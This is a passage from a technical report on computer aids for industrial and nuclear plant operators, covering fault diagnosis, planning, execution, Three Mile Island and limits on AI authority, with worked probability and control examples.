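Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives about 31% for the pump and 69% for the sensor, so one check has reversed the ranking. If the portable meter had shown low flow instead, the probability of a pump fault would have risen to 97%.

The portable meter check is powerful because its result depends strongly on which hypothesis is true. The odds start at four to one in favour of a pump fault, so a result can reverse them only if it is more than four times as likely under a sensor fault as under a pump fault. Normal flow on the portable meter is nine times as likely. The trend from the plant's own flow meter would show low flow in either case, so the odds would stay at four to one however often the operator looked at it.

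An aid that displays "pump fault, 80%" should therefore also show the sensor fault and name the portable meter as the check that distinguishes the two. With these numbers, an operator who acts on the more likely cause is right 80% of the time without the check and 90% with it. Whether the gain is worth a ten-minute walk depends on how fast the vessel is heating. Starting pump B may be the better test, since it restores cooling if pump A was at fault and casts doubt on the sensor if the reading stays low.

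Good troubleshooters seem to work similarly. According to *A Technicians Perspective*, experts rank possible causes by probability, then choose the test that gives the most information for the least time and cost.

The result is only as accurate as the numbers engineers enter, which are often based on judgement because serious faults are rare. If the pump fault had started at 95%, it would still have been the most likely cause after the same check, at 68%. The calculation also goes wrong if it counts the same evidence twice. Treating a second reading from the same portable meter as independent would raise the probability of a sensor fault from 69% to 95%, even if the meter was badly attached and wrong both times.

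### Classifiers and language models

Engineers can train a classifier to diagnose faults by giving it stretches of readings from past or simulated faults, each labeled with its cause. The classifier learns to assign new readings to one of those causes. It can pick up patterns in how readings change over time that nobody has written into an equation. But most plants have few recorded examples of any serious fault, and a classifier trained on a simulation may learn patterns that the real plant does not produce.

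A fault classifier has to choose from its list of faults. Its last step usually turns raw scores into percentages by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If three faults score 2, 0 and 0, the leading one gets 79%. If they score −8, −10 and −10, perhaps because the readings resemble none of the faults, the leading one still gets 79%. The percentage only compares the listed faults with one another, so a high value does not mean that any of them fits.

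Language models can use information that the other methods leave out. Software gives the model the active alarms, a summary of the trends, and relevant passages from manuals, equipment diagrams and maintenance logs. The model returns a ranked list of possible causes with reasons. If the log records that a fitter worked on pump A's coupling last week, the model can move the coupling up the list even if no one has trained it on broken couplings.

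A language model can easily generate a plausible but wrong explanation. It may cite a pressure drop that no instrument recorded, or apply a passage about a different pump. If it writes "80% likely", that figure may not come from a calculation like the one above. Where the plant has residuals or a Bayesian network, it seems safer to use those to rank the causes, and to use the language model to find relevant documents, suggest further causes and put the result into words.

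### Three Mile Island

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania had many alarms on 28 March 1979, but they did not find the cause for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed what the operators saw.

At 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, a relief valve opened to let off pressure, and the reactor scrammed. So far the reactor had responded normally. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to drain through it.

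At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel misled the operators into thinking a valve had shut, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open in an incident a year earlier. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary 28 Mar 79* lists the lack of an indicator showing the valve's actual position among the root causes.

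The operators also misread how much water they had. They judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the system under pressure. The relief valve was at the top of this tank, and while it was open the level rose even as the pressure fell. Two emergency pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had learned never to let the system fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control, so after about two and a half minutes they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The remaining water soon began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. The rising level seemed to confirm that the system had too much water, when it actually had too little.

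Several other readings pointed to the leak:

- The pipe below the relief valve was hot. One procedure gave 200 °F as the sign of an open valve, but the pipe often ran near that temperature because of a small leak. The shift supervisor put the high readings down to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperature reached 285 °F.
- At 4:11 an alarm signalled water in the sump of the containment building.
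- Shortly after 5:00 the main cooling pumps began to shake, because they were pumping steam along with the water. The operators feared damage and had switched off all four by 5:41.

An open relief valve would have explained all of these signs. The operators had to pick them out from more than 100 alarms, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour and a half late, and several instruments went off their scales.

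Somebody finally closed a backup valve at 6:22, which stopped the leak. An operator testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, but also that the crew could think of nothing else to try. The President's Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. It also found that the core would not have been damaged, even with the leaking valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps running.

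A similar event had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned in a memorandum that the same mistake could cause a serious accident. Thirteen months after the memorandum, the operators at Three Mile Island had still received no new instructions.

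An aid that treated the light as a measurement of the valve's position would probably have made the same mistake as the crew. A simple check would have been to watch the pipe's temperature for a few minutes, since a pipe holding only leftover heat cools while one with steam flowing through it stays hot. They could also have closed the backup valve much earlier and watched whether the pressure recovered.

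### How people use right and wrong advice

Correct advice can make up for a lack of experience. In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for US utilities, built an expert system, a program that reasons from specialists' rules, to help technicians find short circuits in turbine controls. Novices could not find the faults unaided, but with the pilot version they took about 65 minutes. Experienced technicians took about 60 minutes without the program and were no faster with it.

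These times do not show what technicians do when a program names the wrong fault. Novices who cannot find a fault unaided are unlikely to notice that the advice is wrong. Experienced technicians can compare it with their own diagnosis, but only if they make one before reading the program's.

An explanation gives the operator something to check, but a fluent account of a pump failure may also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Before installing a diagnostic aid, a plant can test in a simulator which effect is stronger. Operators see right and wrong diagnoses, with and without explanations, and the plant counts how many wrong ones they accept and how many right ones they reject. The sessions also let operators practise with an aid that is sometimes wrong.

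### Checks against a wrong diagnosis

The operators at Three Mile Island decided early that the valve was shut and explained later readings to fit. An aid can make this anchoring worse if it shows a single cause at the start and the operator stops looking. It helps if the aid shows at least two causes, each with the evidence against it, and updates the ranking as readings arrive. The operator can also write down what should happen if the diagnosis is right, for example that the flow will recover within two minutes of starting pump B, and reconsider if it doesn't. A colleague who has not heard the first diagnosis may notice what the crew has explained away.

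None of this helps if the true cause is missing from the list. Suppose the field operator reports something that has a 1% probability under either a pump fault or a flow-meter fault. If those are the only two hypotheses, their probabilities stay at 80% and 20%, because the report is equally likely under both. But suppose the engineer had reserved 5% for unlisted causes and judged the report 50% likely under them. The probability of an unlisted cause then rises to 72%. The 50% is a guess, since nobody knows how an unknown fault behaves, but a rough allowance is better than none. Engineers can test the allowance by removing a known fault from the aid's list and replaying that fault's data. The aid should then report that nothing fits well.

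Faulty sensors are harder to deal with because the operator and the aid usually rely on the same ones. Engineers should label every input as a measurement or a command, so that the aid doesn't treat a command signal, such as the Three Mile Island light, as proof that a valve has moved. The aid can also repeat its diagnosis with each sensor left out in turn. If the ranking of causes changes when one flow meter is left out, the operator knows to confirm that meter's reading by other means.

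Software can require a language model to cite a source for every factual statement in its explanation, either an instrument and a time or a passage in a document. The software can then compare the quoted values with the plant's records and remove any statement that does not match. This catches invented readings but not bad inferences from real ones. Engineers can look for those by changing the reading that the explanation presents as decisive and running the diagnosis again. If the model still ranks the causes in the same order, the explanation probably did not describe what produced the ranking.

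The aid itself may also have failed. O'Hara and colleagues recommend displays that help operators tell whether a problem lies in the automation or in the plant. They also note that reliability is hard to define for a complex operator-support system. A single accuracy figure would hide, for instance, that an aid is good at finding pump faults but poor at finding bad sensors. Operators need an aid's record for each type of fault, including how often it was wrong when it gave a diagnosis a high probability.

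## Planning: choosing a response

When the field operator reports that pump A's coupling has broken, the operator at the desk knows why the cooling water stopped but still has to choose among several responses. A good plan addresses the cause, or at least holds off its consequences. It relies only on working equipment, complies with the plant's procedures, and does no harm in a connected unit. It also has to take effect before the vessel reaches its trip limit.

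Suppose an electrician has disconnected pump B's motor for maintenance. The unit next door could supply cooling water through a cross-connection, and a distillation column downstream needs at least half the normal flow of product. The table compares five plans.

| Plan | Addresses the cause? | Equipment works? | Procedure permits it? | Connected units safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start pump B | Yes | **No**, the motor is disconnected | Yes | Yes |
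| Borrow cooling water from next door | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No**, a compressor there would overheat |
| Bypass the temperature trip and repair pump A | Yes, but too late | Yes | **No** | **No**, if the vessel overheats |
| Cut the feed to 40% | Partly, the vessel heats more slowly | Yes | Yes | **No**, the column gets too little product |
| Shut the process down in an orderly way | It removes the need for cooling | Yes | Yes | Yes, the column can run on stored product |

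All five responses start from the same correct diagnosis, but the maintenance log, the compressor's load and the column's minimum flow rule out all except the shutdown. The operator didn't need this information to find the broken coupling, so a good diagnostic aid may not have access to it.

Operators can sometimes plan safely without a diagnosis. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms, such as cooling water close to boiling, before they knew the cause. A rule to keep the emergency pumps running in that condition would have protected the core even if nobody suspected the relief valve. But a response to symptoms has to suit every likely cause, so it may shut the plant down when a small repair would have been enough.

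### How much of the plan the machine supplies

The simplest planning aid finds the relevant procedure, such as the one for a loss of cooling water, and displays it. The operator reads it and works out which parts apply. A computer-based procedure that reads plant data does some of this work. For instance, it can mark pump B as unavailable and go straight to the steps for a plant without a standby pump. In both cases, engineers wrote the plan in advance.

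Other aids assemble a plan for the situation. One might list three options with the cost of each and leave the choice to the operator. Another might recommend a single option, such as a shutdown, which saves him the comparison but hides the alternatives. The most automated aid that still leaves him the decision produces a complete plan, with every step, target and waiting time filled in. He approves or rejects it as a whole, which is operation by consent applied to planning.

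How far to automate the choice of response depends partly on how predictable the result is. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommends keeping decisions with uncertain and risky consequences at the lower levels of automation. Handing an aircraft over to another controller has a predictable result, but an instruction to a pilot is less certain because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. In the cooling example, changing over to an identical pump is also predictable, while the result of borrowing water depends on what the operator next door does with his compressor. The same aid could reasonably give a single recommendation for the changeover and a list of options when the plan involves another unit.

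### Computer-based procedures

Procedures guide nearly all work in a nuclear plant. *Requirements for Control Room Computer-Based Procedures for use in Hybrid Control Rooms* (Le Blanc, Oxstrand and Joe, 2015) describes the problems with paper procedures. They cover many plant conditions, so they are long and only small portions apply to a given task. Operators flip between sections and may miss a step when they return after an interruption. Plants have added routines to prevent missed steps, such as marking each step by hand, but these take time and attention away from the task.

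The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) sorts computer-based procedures into three types in its standard 1786. The table follows Le Blanc and colleagues' adaptation of the 2011 edition.

| Capability | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display a procedure, with links within and between procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Show plant readings inside the steps | No | Yes | Yes |
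| Evaluate the logic of a step and show the result | No | Yes | Yes |
| Link to plant displays and on-screen controls in a separate system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Include on-screen controls in the procedure itself | No | No | Yes |
| Run a sequence of steps when the operator commands it | No | No | Yes |

A type 1 system is an electronic document. Type 2 adds most of the help with planning, and type 3 adds functions for execution. IEEE has revised the standard twice since 2011. The current edition, which IEEE (2026) lists as approved in February 2026, is a recommended practice, whereas the earlier ones were guides. A plant buying a system should check the definitions in that edition.

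The software evaluates a step's logic by replacing its words with conditions it can test. Take the step "If pump A is not delivering water and pump B is available, start pump B." Each condition can be true or false, or unknown if an instrument has failed. If pump B is unavailable, the combined condition is false whatever the flow meter reads, and the system can move on. If pump B is available but the flow meter has failed, the result is unknown, and the system should stop and ask the operator to check whether water is flowing. Software that treats a missing reading as zero would register pump A as failed.

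Le Blanc and colleagues want the logic to be understandable and transparent to operators. As in diagnosis, the software has to distinguish commands from measurements. Without that distinction, a step such as "Check that the relief valve is closed" would have passed at Three Mile Island.

Some steps apply throughout a procedure, such as an instruction to shut down if the vessel ever passes 98 °C. Unlike a paper procedure, the system can keep checking that condition while the operator works on later steps. It can also compare procedures that different people are carrying out. If the control room isolates a section of pipe, the system can warn a field team whose own procedure needs that section.

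Chemical plants have a similar scheme in ISA-106, the International Society of Automation's standard on automating procedures. Its scope includes startups, shutdowns and abnormal situations (ISA, 2023). Control Global's *Envision procedural automation in your future* explains that each task has three parts (command, perform and verify) that people and computers can share. For example, an operator might command a valve to open, the computer might move it, and a field operator might verify that it has moved.

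Software can only evaluate a procedure that someone has written down. According to Yokogawa's *ISA-106 and Concepts of Procedural Automation*, few plants have adequately documented procedures, and many depend on the skill of a few people. Yokogawa sells control systems, so it has an interest in saying this, but a plant can easily check its own procedures. If two experienced operators change over the same pump in different ways, the engineers have to decide which way is right before they automate the task.

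### Recommending and critiquing

A system that recommends gives its plan first for the operator to judge, while one that critiques waits for the operator's plan and points out any faults it finds. Some computer-based procedures already do a limited form of critiquing. Le Blanc and colleagues say that if the plant's operating mode rules out a task, the system should notify the operator and disallow the task unless the operator overrides the restriction. O'Hara and colleagues likewise recommend that automation monitor operators' actions, as far as possible, and warn them when an error is likely.

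Recommending is faster, and works well when the machine is right. Critiquing makes the operator think about the problem before he sees an answer, which should help him when the machine is wrong. A small calculation shows how the two balance. The rates in it are invented:

- An operator working alone chooses a good plan 80% of the time.
- When the machine recommends a good plan, he always accepts it. When it recommends a bad one, he notices and finds a good one 30% of the time.
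- When the machine critiques and its own judgement is right, it objects only to his bad plans, and he corrects four out of five of them.
- When the machine critiques and its judgement is wrong, it objects to his good plans and misses the bad ones. He gives up one good plan in five.

| How often the machine's judgement is right | Good final plans with recommending | Good final plans with critiquing |
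|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| 90% | 93.0% | 92.8% |
| 80% | 86.0% | 89.6% |

At 90%, recommending and critiquing perform almost equally well overall, but they fail in different situations. When the machine is wrong, the operator ends up with a good plan 30% of the time with recommending and 64% with critiquing. This difference matters a lot if the machine's errors are concentrated in unusual disturbances, where a bad plan is likely to do the most damage. But critiquing requires the operator to enter a plan that the machine can read, and he may not have time when the vessel is minutes from a trip.

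The crucial figure is how often operators reject bad recommendations, and experiments suggest that the design of the aid can change it. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied 30 airline pilots who used a computer system to plan routes in flight. They were concerned that planning software relies on an incomplete model of the world, which makes it brittle in situations its designers did not anticipate. They compared alternative designs and had the pilots think aloud as they worked. The design strongly influenced the pilots' reasoning and performance. How its features affected the pilots' exploration of the problem and their decisions also depended on the type of scenario.

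Researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* examined when a computer's suggestions help or harm a dispatcher's planning. Pilots and dispatchers do different work from plant operators, so the size of any effect may well differ in a control room. But because the effect depended on the scenario, a plant that tests a planning aid only on routine disturbances could easily miss the cases in which a suggestion misleads operators. The tests should include some cases where the obvious recommendation is wrong.

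A compromise is to let the operator enter a rough plan, such as "cut feed, then shut down if no cooling in 15 minutes", before the machine shows its own. This loses a few seconds if the plans agree, but lets the operator compare them if they differ. For very fast disturbances, the machine could skip this step and recommend a plan immediately.

### Optimisers and learned advisers

A model-based optimiser uses equations that describe the plant to search for the best plan. The most established kind in process plants is model predictive control. It predicts how the plant will respond to different series of control moves, picks the series that best meets its objective within the limits, makes the first move and repeats the calculation with fresh readings. Plants mostly use it to run processes efficiently in normal conditions. In an advisory version, the program displays its moves and the operator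 decides whether to make them.

Suppose the electrician can reconnect pump B's motor in 15 minutes. The vessel is at 95 °C, it trips at 100 °C, and without cooling it heats by 0.5 degrees a minute at full feed. To keep things simple, assume that the heating rate is proportional to the feed. If F is the feed as a fraction of normal, the temperature after t minutes is 95 + 0.5 × F × t. The engineers want the vessel to stay at or below 98 °C, and the optimiser should lose as little production as possible. So it looks for the largest F that satisfies

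95 + 0.5 × F × 15 ≤ 98

and finds F = 0.4. Feeding at 40% for 15 minutes costs 9 minutes' worth of production.

This plan starves the distillation column. The optimiser proposed it because its constraints did not include the column. With the extra condition that F must be at least 0.5, the vessel would reach 98.75 °C, so the problem has no solution. If the optimiser reports this, the operator learns that cutting the feed won't be enough by itself.

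Even with every limit in the model, an optimiser tends to choose plans right at the edge of those limits, because the plan that loses the least production is usually there. If the electrician needs 25 minutes instead of 15, the vessel at 40% feed reaches 100 °C and trips, whereas at 20% feed it would be at 97.5 °C. Running at 20% loses 12 minutes' production over the first 15 minutes, only 3 more than running at 40%. An optimiser should therefore show how wrong its assumptions can be before a plan fails, as well as how much production the plan loses.

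In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward in each situation. It can then recommend an action quickly because it does not have to search for a plan from scratch. But its advice depends on the reward the engineers chose. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the electrician takes 25 minutes or more, which would cause a trip at 40% feed. If the reward counts a trip as 100 minutes of lost production, the average loss from this risk is 2 minutes. That is less than the 3 minutes of production saved by running at 40% instead of 20%, so the program learns to recommend 40%. If a trip really stops the plant for 12 hours, the average loss is over 14 minutes, and 20% is better.

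An operator can't see that mistake in the recommendation itself. Engineers can look for it by testing the adviser on situations where experienced operators agree on the response. They also need to know which faults the simulator included. If training never included a disconnected standby pump, the adviser can't have learned how to respond to one, but it will still recommend an action.

Language models can use written records for planning, as they do for diagnosis. Given the maintenance log, the loss-of-cooling procedure and tonight's readings, a model could identify that pump B is under repair and draft a shutdown plan. A similar division of work seems sensible, with the language model gathering the constraints and drafting the options while a physical model calculates temperatures and times.

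### AI assistants in US nuclear plants

In August 2026 the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) became available across the North American nuclear fleet. The company Atomic Canyon (2026) developed it with three industry bodies, including the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). According to a Russian summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), nearly all of the 94 operating US reactors became able to use AI in their work during 2026, and most had begun to do so. The makers' own documents describe a more modest role for NIVA than advising reactor operators during disturbances.

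NIVA launched with two assistants that search documents. One answers plain-language questions using regulations, guidance and technical reports, and the other finds accounts of similar events at other plants. Each answer cites its source records. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as a way for plant operators to navigate massive amounts of documents. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that a related product works inside a single plant and connects to that plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. This brings it closer to an operator's plan, but it still uses records rather than live readings.

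A third NIVA assistant, for troubleshooting, would come closer to planning. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of EPRI slides for an NRC symposium in March, describes the assistant's purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". The slides scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, and Atomic Canyon was aiming for a pilot later in the year. Nuclear Engineering International expects it to suggest possible equipment failures and lead staff through technical questions step by step, with citations that engineers can check before acting.

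Nuclearn, another supplier, already uses sensor data. Its Equipment AI combines sensor trends with work history, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose equipment problems and deal with alarms in real time. Nuclearn (2026) says the product is live at several nuclear plants and has significantly improved alarm response time, but its announcement gives no figures. The announcement mainly describes diagnosis, and the user in its description is an engineer. In a later announcement about a partnership with the simulator company GSE Solutions, Nuclearn (2026) lists "AI-assisted operator decision support" among the capabilities it will build.

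So at least one of these products reads live plant data, but none of the announcements describes a product in service that recommends control actions to a reactor crew during a disturbance. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects nuclear plants to need people to run them for the foreseeable future, because the decisions are high-risk and tightly regulated.

### Testing a plan before approving it

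An operator can approve a machine's plan without checking the maintenance log or thinking about the column. If 97% of the plans are good, approving all of them is right 97% of the time, so the habit is hard to notice from the results. Over 200 plans, though, about six should be bad, and the chance that none are is roughly 0.2%. If the operators have rejected none of the 200, either the machine is better than the engineers thought or some bad plans have gone through. The plant can find out which by reviewing a sample of the approved plans and by slipping a few bad ones into simulator sessions.

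The approval screen can make it easier for the operator to check the plan properly. For each condition the plan must satisfy, it can show the evidence and when it was recorded, such as "pump B available, maintenance log, 21:40". It can also state what should happen next if the plan is working, so the operator has a reason to stop partway if it doesn't happen. Software can test each command again before it goes to the plant, but it will only catch violations of rules it has been given.

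*Outdated procedures.* AI assistants that search by meaning can make this old problem worse. Atomic Canyon's search models turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning, and a search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Two revisions of the same procedure may differ only in one valve number, so their lists will be almost identical and the search may well return the old revision. Filtering by revision before searching limits the assistant to the current approved version. The screen should also show the revision number. Procedures also have to be linked to the record of plant changes, because a current revision can still describe a pump that was replaced last month.

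A language model can also invent a step, or give the right step for the wrong equipment. Having it search verified documents reduces the risk, but it can still combine two genuine passages into a plan that neither supports. In Appleyard's *Working smarter in nuclear*, Nuclearn co-founder Jerrold Vincent says the company's AI "doesn't hallucinate" because it searches verified documents. By contrast, the EPRI slides on NIVA carry a warning that all their screenshots show unverified output.

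In a system for nuclear plants developed by researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, a program called PRO-AID finds faults from plant data and physical models, and a language model only explains them. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that a layer between the two restricts what the model can output, to eliminate hallucinations. A planning aid could use the same idea by letting the model select steps from approved procedures but not write new ones. Software would check that every step is in the current revision and that every pump and valve named in it exists in the plant. It should also list the steps the model left out, because a plan made only of approved steps can still be dangerous if it omits the step that opens the discharge valve.

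A planning aid that ranks plans by lost production may put an orderly shutdown sixth and display only the top three, so the operator never sees it. Plants can require the aid to always list a safe shutdown and the result of doing nothing for the next few minutes. The aid can also show which plans it rejected and why. If it rejected a cross-connection because of a compressor in the neighboring unit, the operator can radio that unit to check whether the compressor is running. Engineers can look for missing options by replaying past disturbances and checking whether the aid's list includes the plan the crew used.

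## Execution: acting on the plant

An approved plan affects the plant only when valves move and motors start. In the cooling example, the operator needs pump B to deliver water. His command passes through several layers of equipment first, and any layer can change it or fail to carry it out.

### From request to valve

Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant records each of these layers separately. Its reactor produces hydrogen, and a controller holds the pressure at 3 bar by releasing gas through a vent valve. The table shows what happens to a command sent to that valve after a fault has limited its opening to 20%. The openings in the first two rows are invented.

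| Stage | What happens | Vent opening |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the basic control system | The pressure is above its target, so the controller calls for a wider opening | 60% |
| Supervisory change | The operator or an AI agent lowers the pressure target, which increases the request | 80% |
| Override by the safety instrumented system | The pressure reaches 4 bar, and the system commands the valve to open fully | 100% |
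| Delivery | The faulty valve opens as far as it can | 20% |

Each command was correct, but the gas still can't get out fast enough, and repeating the commands won't help. Other equipment may help, so the same override also stops the heating and opens a separate blowdown valve. Similarly, starting a standby pump after the duty pump trips works because the command goes to a healthy machine.

A command can also be wrong because of a bad reading. In another of Vyas and Mercangöz's faults, the pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. With the reactor at 3 bar, the controller receives a reading of 1.8 bar and closes the vent to raise the pressure. Without intervention, the reading would settle at 3 bar while the real pressure settled at 4.2 bar. The safety instrumented system intervenes at 4 bar because the simulation gives it the true pressure. In a real plant, it would have to rely on separate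 sensors, which can also fail.

The operator therefore needs feedback from the plant to know whether a command worked. After he starts pump B, several signals can reach his screen:

- The control system has sent the command.
- The motor is running.
- The pressure just after the pump has risen.
- The flow of cooling water has recovered.
- The vessel has stopped heating up.

The valve light at Three Mile Island was the first kind of signal on this list. A running motor is better evidence, but pump A's motor kept running after its coupling broke. The flow and temperature show whether the vessel is being cooled, though the temperature may take minutes to respond. An automatic changeover can use all these signals if it has a time limit for each, such as 20 seconds for the pressure and one minute for the flow, and stops when a signal is late.

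Even direct measurements need periodic checks. In February 2021, after a recalibration, staff reported that Purdue University's research reactor had run above the power limit in its technical specifications, though it stayed within its safety limit. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 28, 2021* (2021), the corrections they considered included one to the constant that converts the activity of a gold foil into reactor power. An automatic controller that held the indicated power at its target would have made the same error.

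### From manual steps to autonomous action

In manual execution, the operator gets feedback after every step and can stop whenever something looks wrong. But he can forget to open pump B's discharge valve if another alarm interrupts him.

An automated sequence takes over some of the steps. During the startup of a distillation column, for example, it might fill the column, stop at a hold point until a field operator confirms that the drain valves are closed, and then turn on the heat. The plant has to be able to stay safely at each hold point for as long as confirmation takes, so a changeover should not pause after stopping pump A and before pump B delivers water. *Automating execution of surveillance procedures for NPP main control rooms* (2024) describes such sequences in type 3 procedure systems in nuclear plants as suitable for steps that need little oversight and that operators have the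 procedures and training to carry out by hand.

A machine that operates by consent takes no action if the operator doesn't answer, while one with a veto window goes ahead unless the operator stops it within a set time.

The better default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the machine's proposals are right 80% of the time, and the operator is too busy to answer. If a needed action doesn't happen, the vessel trips and the plant loses 12 hours of production. Waiting therefore loses 0.8 × 12, or 9.6 hours, on average. An unnecessary pump changeover loses only 10 minutes, so going ahead with a changeover loses 0.2 × 10, or 2 minutes, on average. But if the proposal is to borrow cooling water from the unit next door, a mistake could damage the compressor there and lose three days. Going ahead then loses 0.2 × 72, or 14.4 hours, on average, which is more than waiting loses.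 A veto window is therefore better for the changeover, and requiring consent is better for borrowing water.

The window also has to fit the time available. A vessel at 95 °C that heats by half a degree a minute trips at 100 °C after 10 minutes. If pump B needs one minute to restore cooling and the engineers want two minutes in reserve, the window can last at most seven minutes. The operator can check the readings in that time, but a field operator may not be able to reach the pump and report back. At two degrees a minute, the vessel trips after two and a half minutes, so there is no time for a window.

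Operation by exception requires engineers to define the exceptions, such as cutting the feed, in advance. A situation nobody thought of may count as ordinary, and the machine will then act without approval. One remedy is to require approval whenever the monitoring statistic T² or Q is above its limit and no known fault explains why.

A scram has long been autonomous because it can't wait for a person. Suppose a fault makes a reactor's power grow exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10 seconds. Power rises from 100% to 120% in 10 × ln 1.2, or 1.8 seconds, which hardly gives an operator time to read the alarm. If the same growth starts at 1% power, it takes 48 seconds to reach 120%, and a trip that depends only on the power level does nothing for nearly all of that time. A trip on the rate of change can act much sooner. The design that the NRC published for the digital controls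 of Purdue's reactor has three trips on high power and one on a high rate of change.

People are also inconsistent. A crew that usually responds within a minute may take ten on a bad night, but a scram has to work every time. Automatic scrams are easier to justify because a mistaken one mostly costs money. In some new designs, the case for automation may extend beyond shutdown. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceNukes wins DARPA Fat Cat deal for Kilopower test* reports that DARPA, the US military's research agency, calls the rapid changes in small fast reactors "too complex for human operators to manage independently". DARPA is funding work on fully autonomous control of such reactors, which has to adjust power continually as well as shut the reactor down.

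### Limits on authority

An AI system that may act on the plant doesn't need access to everything in it. Vyas and Mercangöz's agents can choose from a closed list of five commands:

- change a controller's target
- change the feed rate
- start a standby pump
- operate certain auxiliary equipment, such as emergency cooling
- do nothing

They can also acknowledge alarms, and can request the reset of some protective overrides once the readings have returned to safe values. They cannot retune controllers, write a valve position directly, change a trip limit or bypass the safety instrumented system. Each plan can contain at most three commands.

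Every target also has a permitted range. An agent can set the reactor temperature anywhere from 325 to 340 K, and the safety instrumented system cuts the heating at 348 K. For pressure, the range is 2.5 to 3.4 bar, with the override at 4 bar. The gap leaves room for the reading to overshoot its target. But Vyas and Mercangöz warn that a permitted target is not always safe. A higher temperature may be fine in normal operation but dangerous when the vent is stuck at 20%.

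One tested set of checks depends on the plant's condition and the type of action. After a plant trip, the checks reject changes to controller targets. Before an agent opens the blowdown valve, they require evidence about the pressure and a recovery plan, because the released gas can't be put back.

It generally makes sense to try reversible actions before irreversible ones. The operator can stop pump B again within seconds and restore a reduced feed within minutes, but recovering from a shutdown may take hours. Reversibility also depends on how the plant changes after the command. An operator can reopen a cooling valve, but this may be too late if the vessel has already overheated. Engineers should therefore classify an action by the state the plant could reach before somebody notices the mistake.

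Trying the reversible action first also uses up time. If the vessel will trip in 10 minutes and an orderly shutdown takes 6 minutes to stop the heating, the shutdown has to begin within 4 minutes. The machine can start pump B immediately, but it should display that deadline and prepare the shutdown while it waits for the flow to recover.

All these limits are more dependable when the control system enforces them than when the AI software does. A language model may not follow an instruction in its prompt not to exceed 340 K, but a range check in the controller works whatever the model outputs, even if an intruder has taken over the computer that runs the model.

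### Mode confusion and the return of control

The operator put the flow controller in manual while replacing pump A. If he forgets to switch it back, the valve won't move when the plant increases production two hours later and the vessel needs more cooling. He may then waste time looking for a fault in a controller that is working correctly in manual. This is mode confusion, in which a person expects equipment to behave as if it were in a different mode.

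More levels of automation create more ways to make this mistake. If a machine changes over pumps at night unless the operator objects, but during the day only with his approval, an operator on the early shift may expect it to act when it is waiting for him. The screen should show the current mode, who or what last changed it, and what the machine will do next if nobody intervenes. *Automating execution of surveillance procedures for NPP main control rooms* draws on experience in aviation to warn that pilots who lose track of what the automation is doing can be out of the loop and may not notice when it fails.

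Switching modes can itself disturb the plant. The controllers in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation calculate their output as

output = b + P + I

where b is a fixed starting value, P is proportional to the current gap between reading and target, and I builds up from past gaps. Suppose b is 40%, P is 5% and I has built up to 50% while pump A was failing. The operator has set the valve to 50% by hand. If he switches to automatic, the output jumps to 95%. To prevent this, the controller sets I to 50 − 40 − 5, or 5%, at the moment of switching, so the valve starts from where he left it. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

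A person who takes over from a machine needs something similar, but no formula can supply it. He has to understand the plant's state and also what the machine has been doing about it. In Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, this is the starting problem: working out both under stress may take longer than handling the situation without automation would have. Their answer is for the machine to consult the human early, while it still has some ability to cope. The process has four steps:

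1. The machine identifies that it is nearing a limit on what it can do or is allowed to do.
2. It evaluates whether, when and how to inform the human, taking into account how busy he is.
3. The human takes in the information and responds.
4. The machine carries out the solution.

One example comes from air traffic control. Two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, and the most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly right. That would take it too near the neighbouring sector, and the machine has no authority to arrange this with the controller there. So it consults its own controller while the turn would still work. If its controller can't get permission, the aircraft can turn left and fly a longer route.

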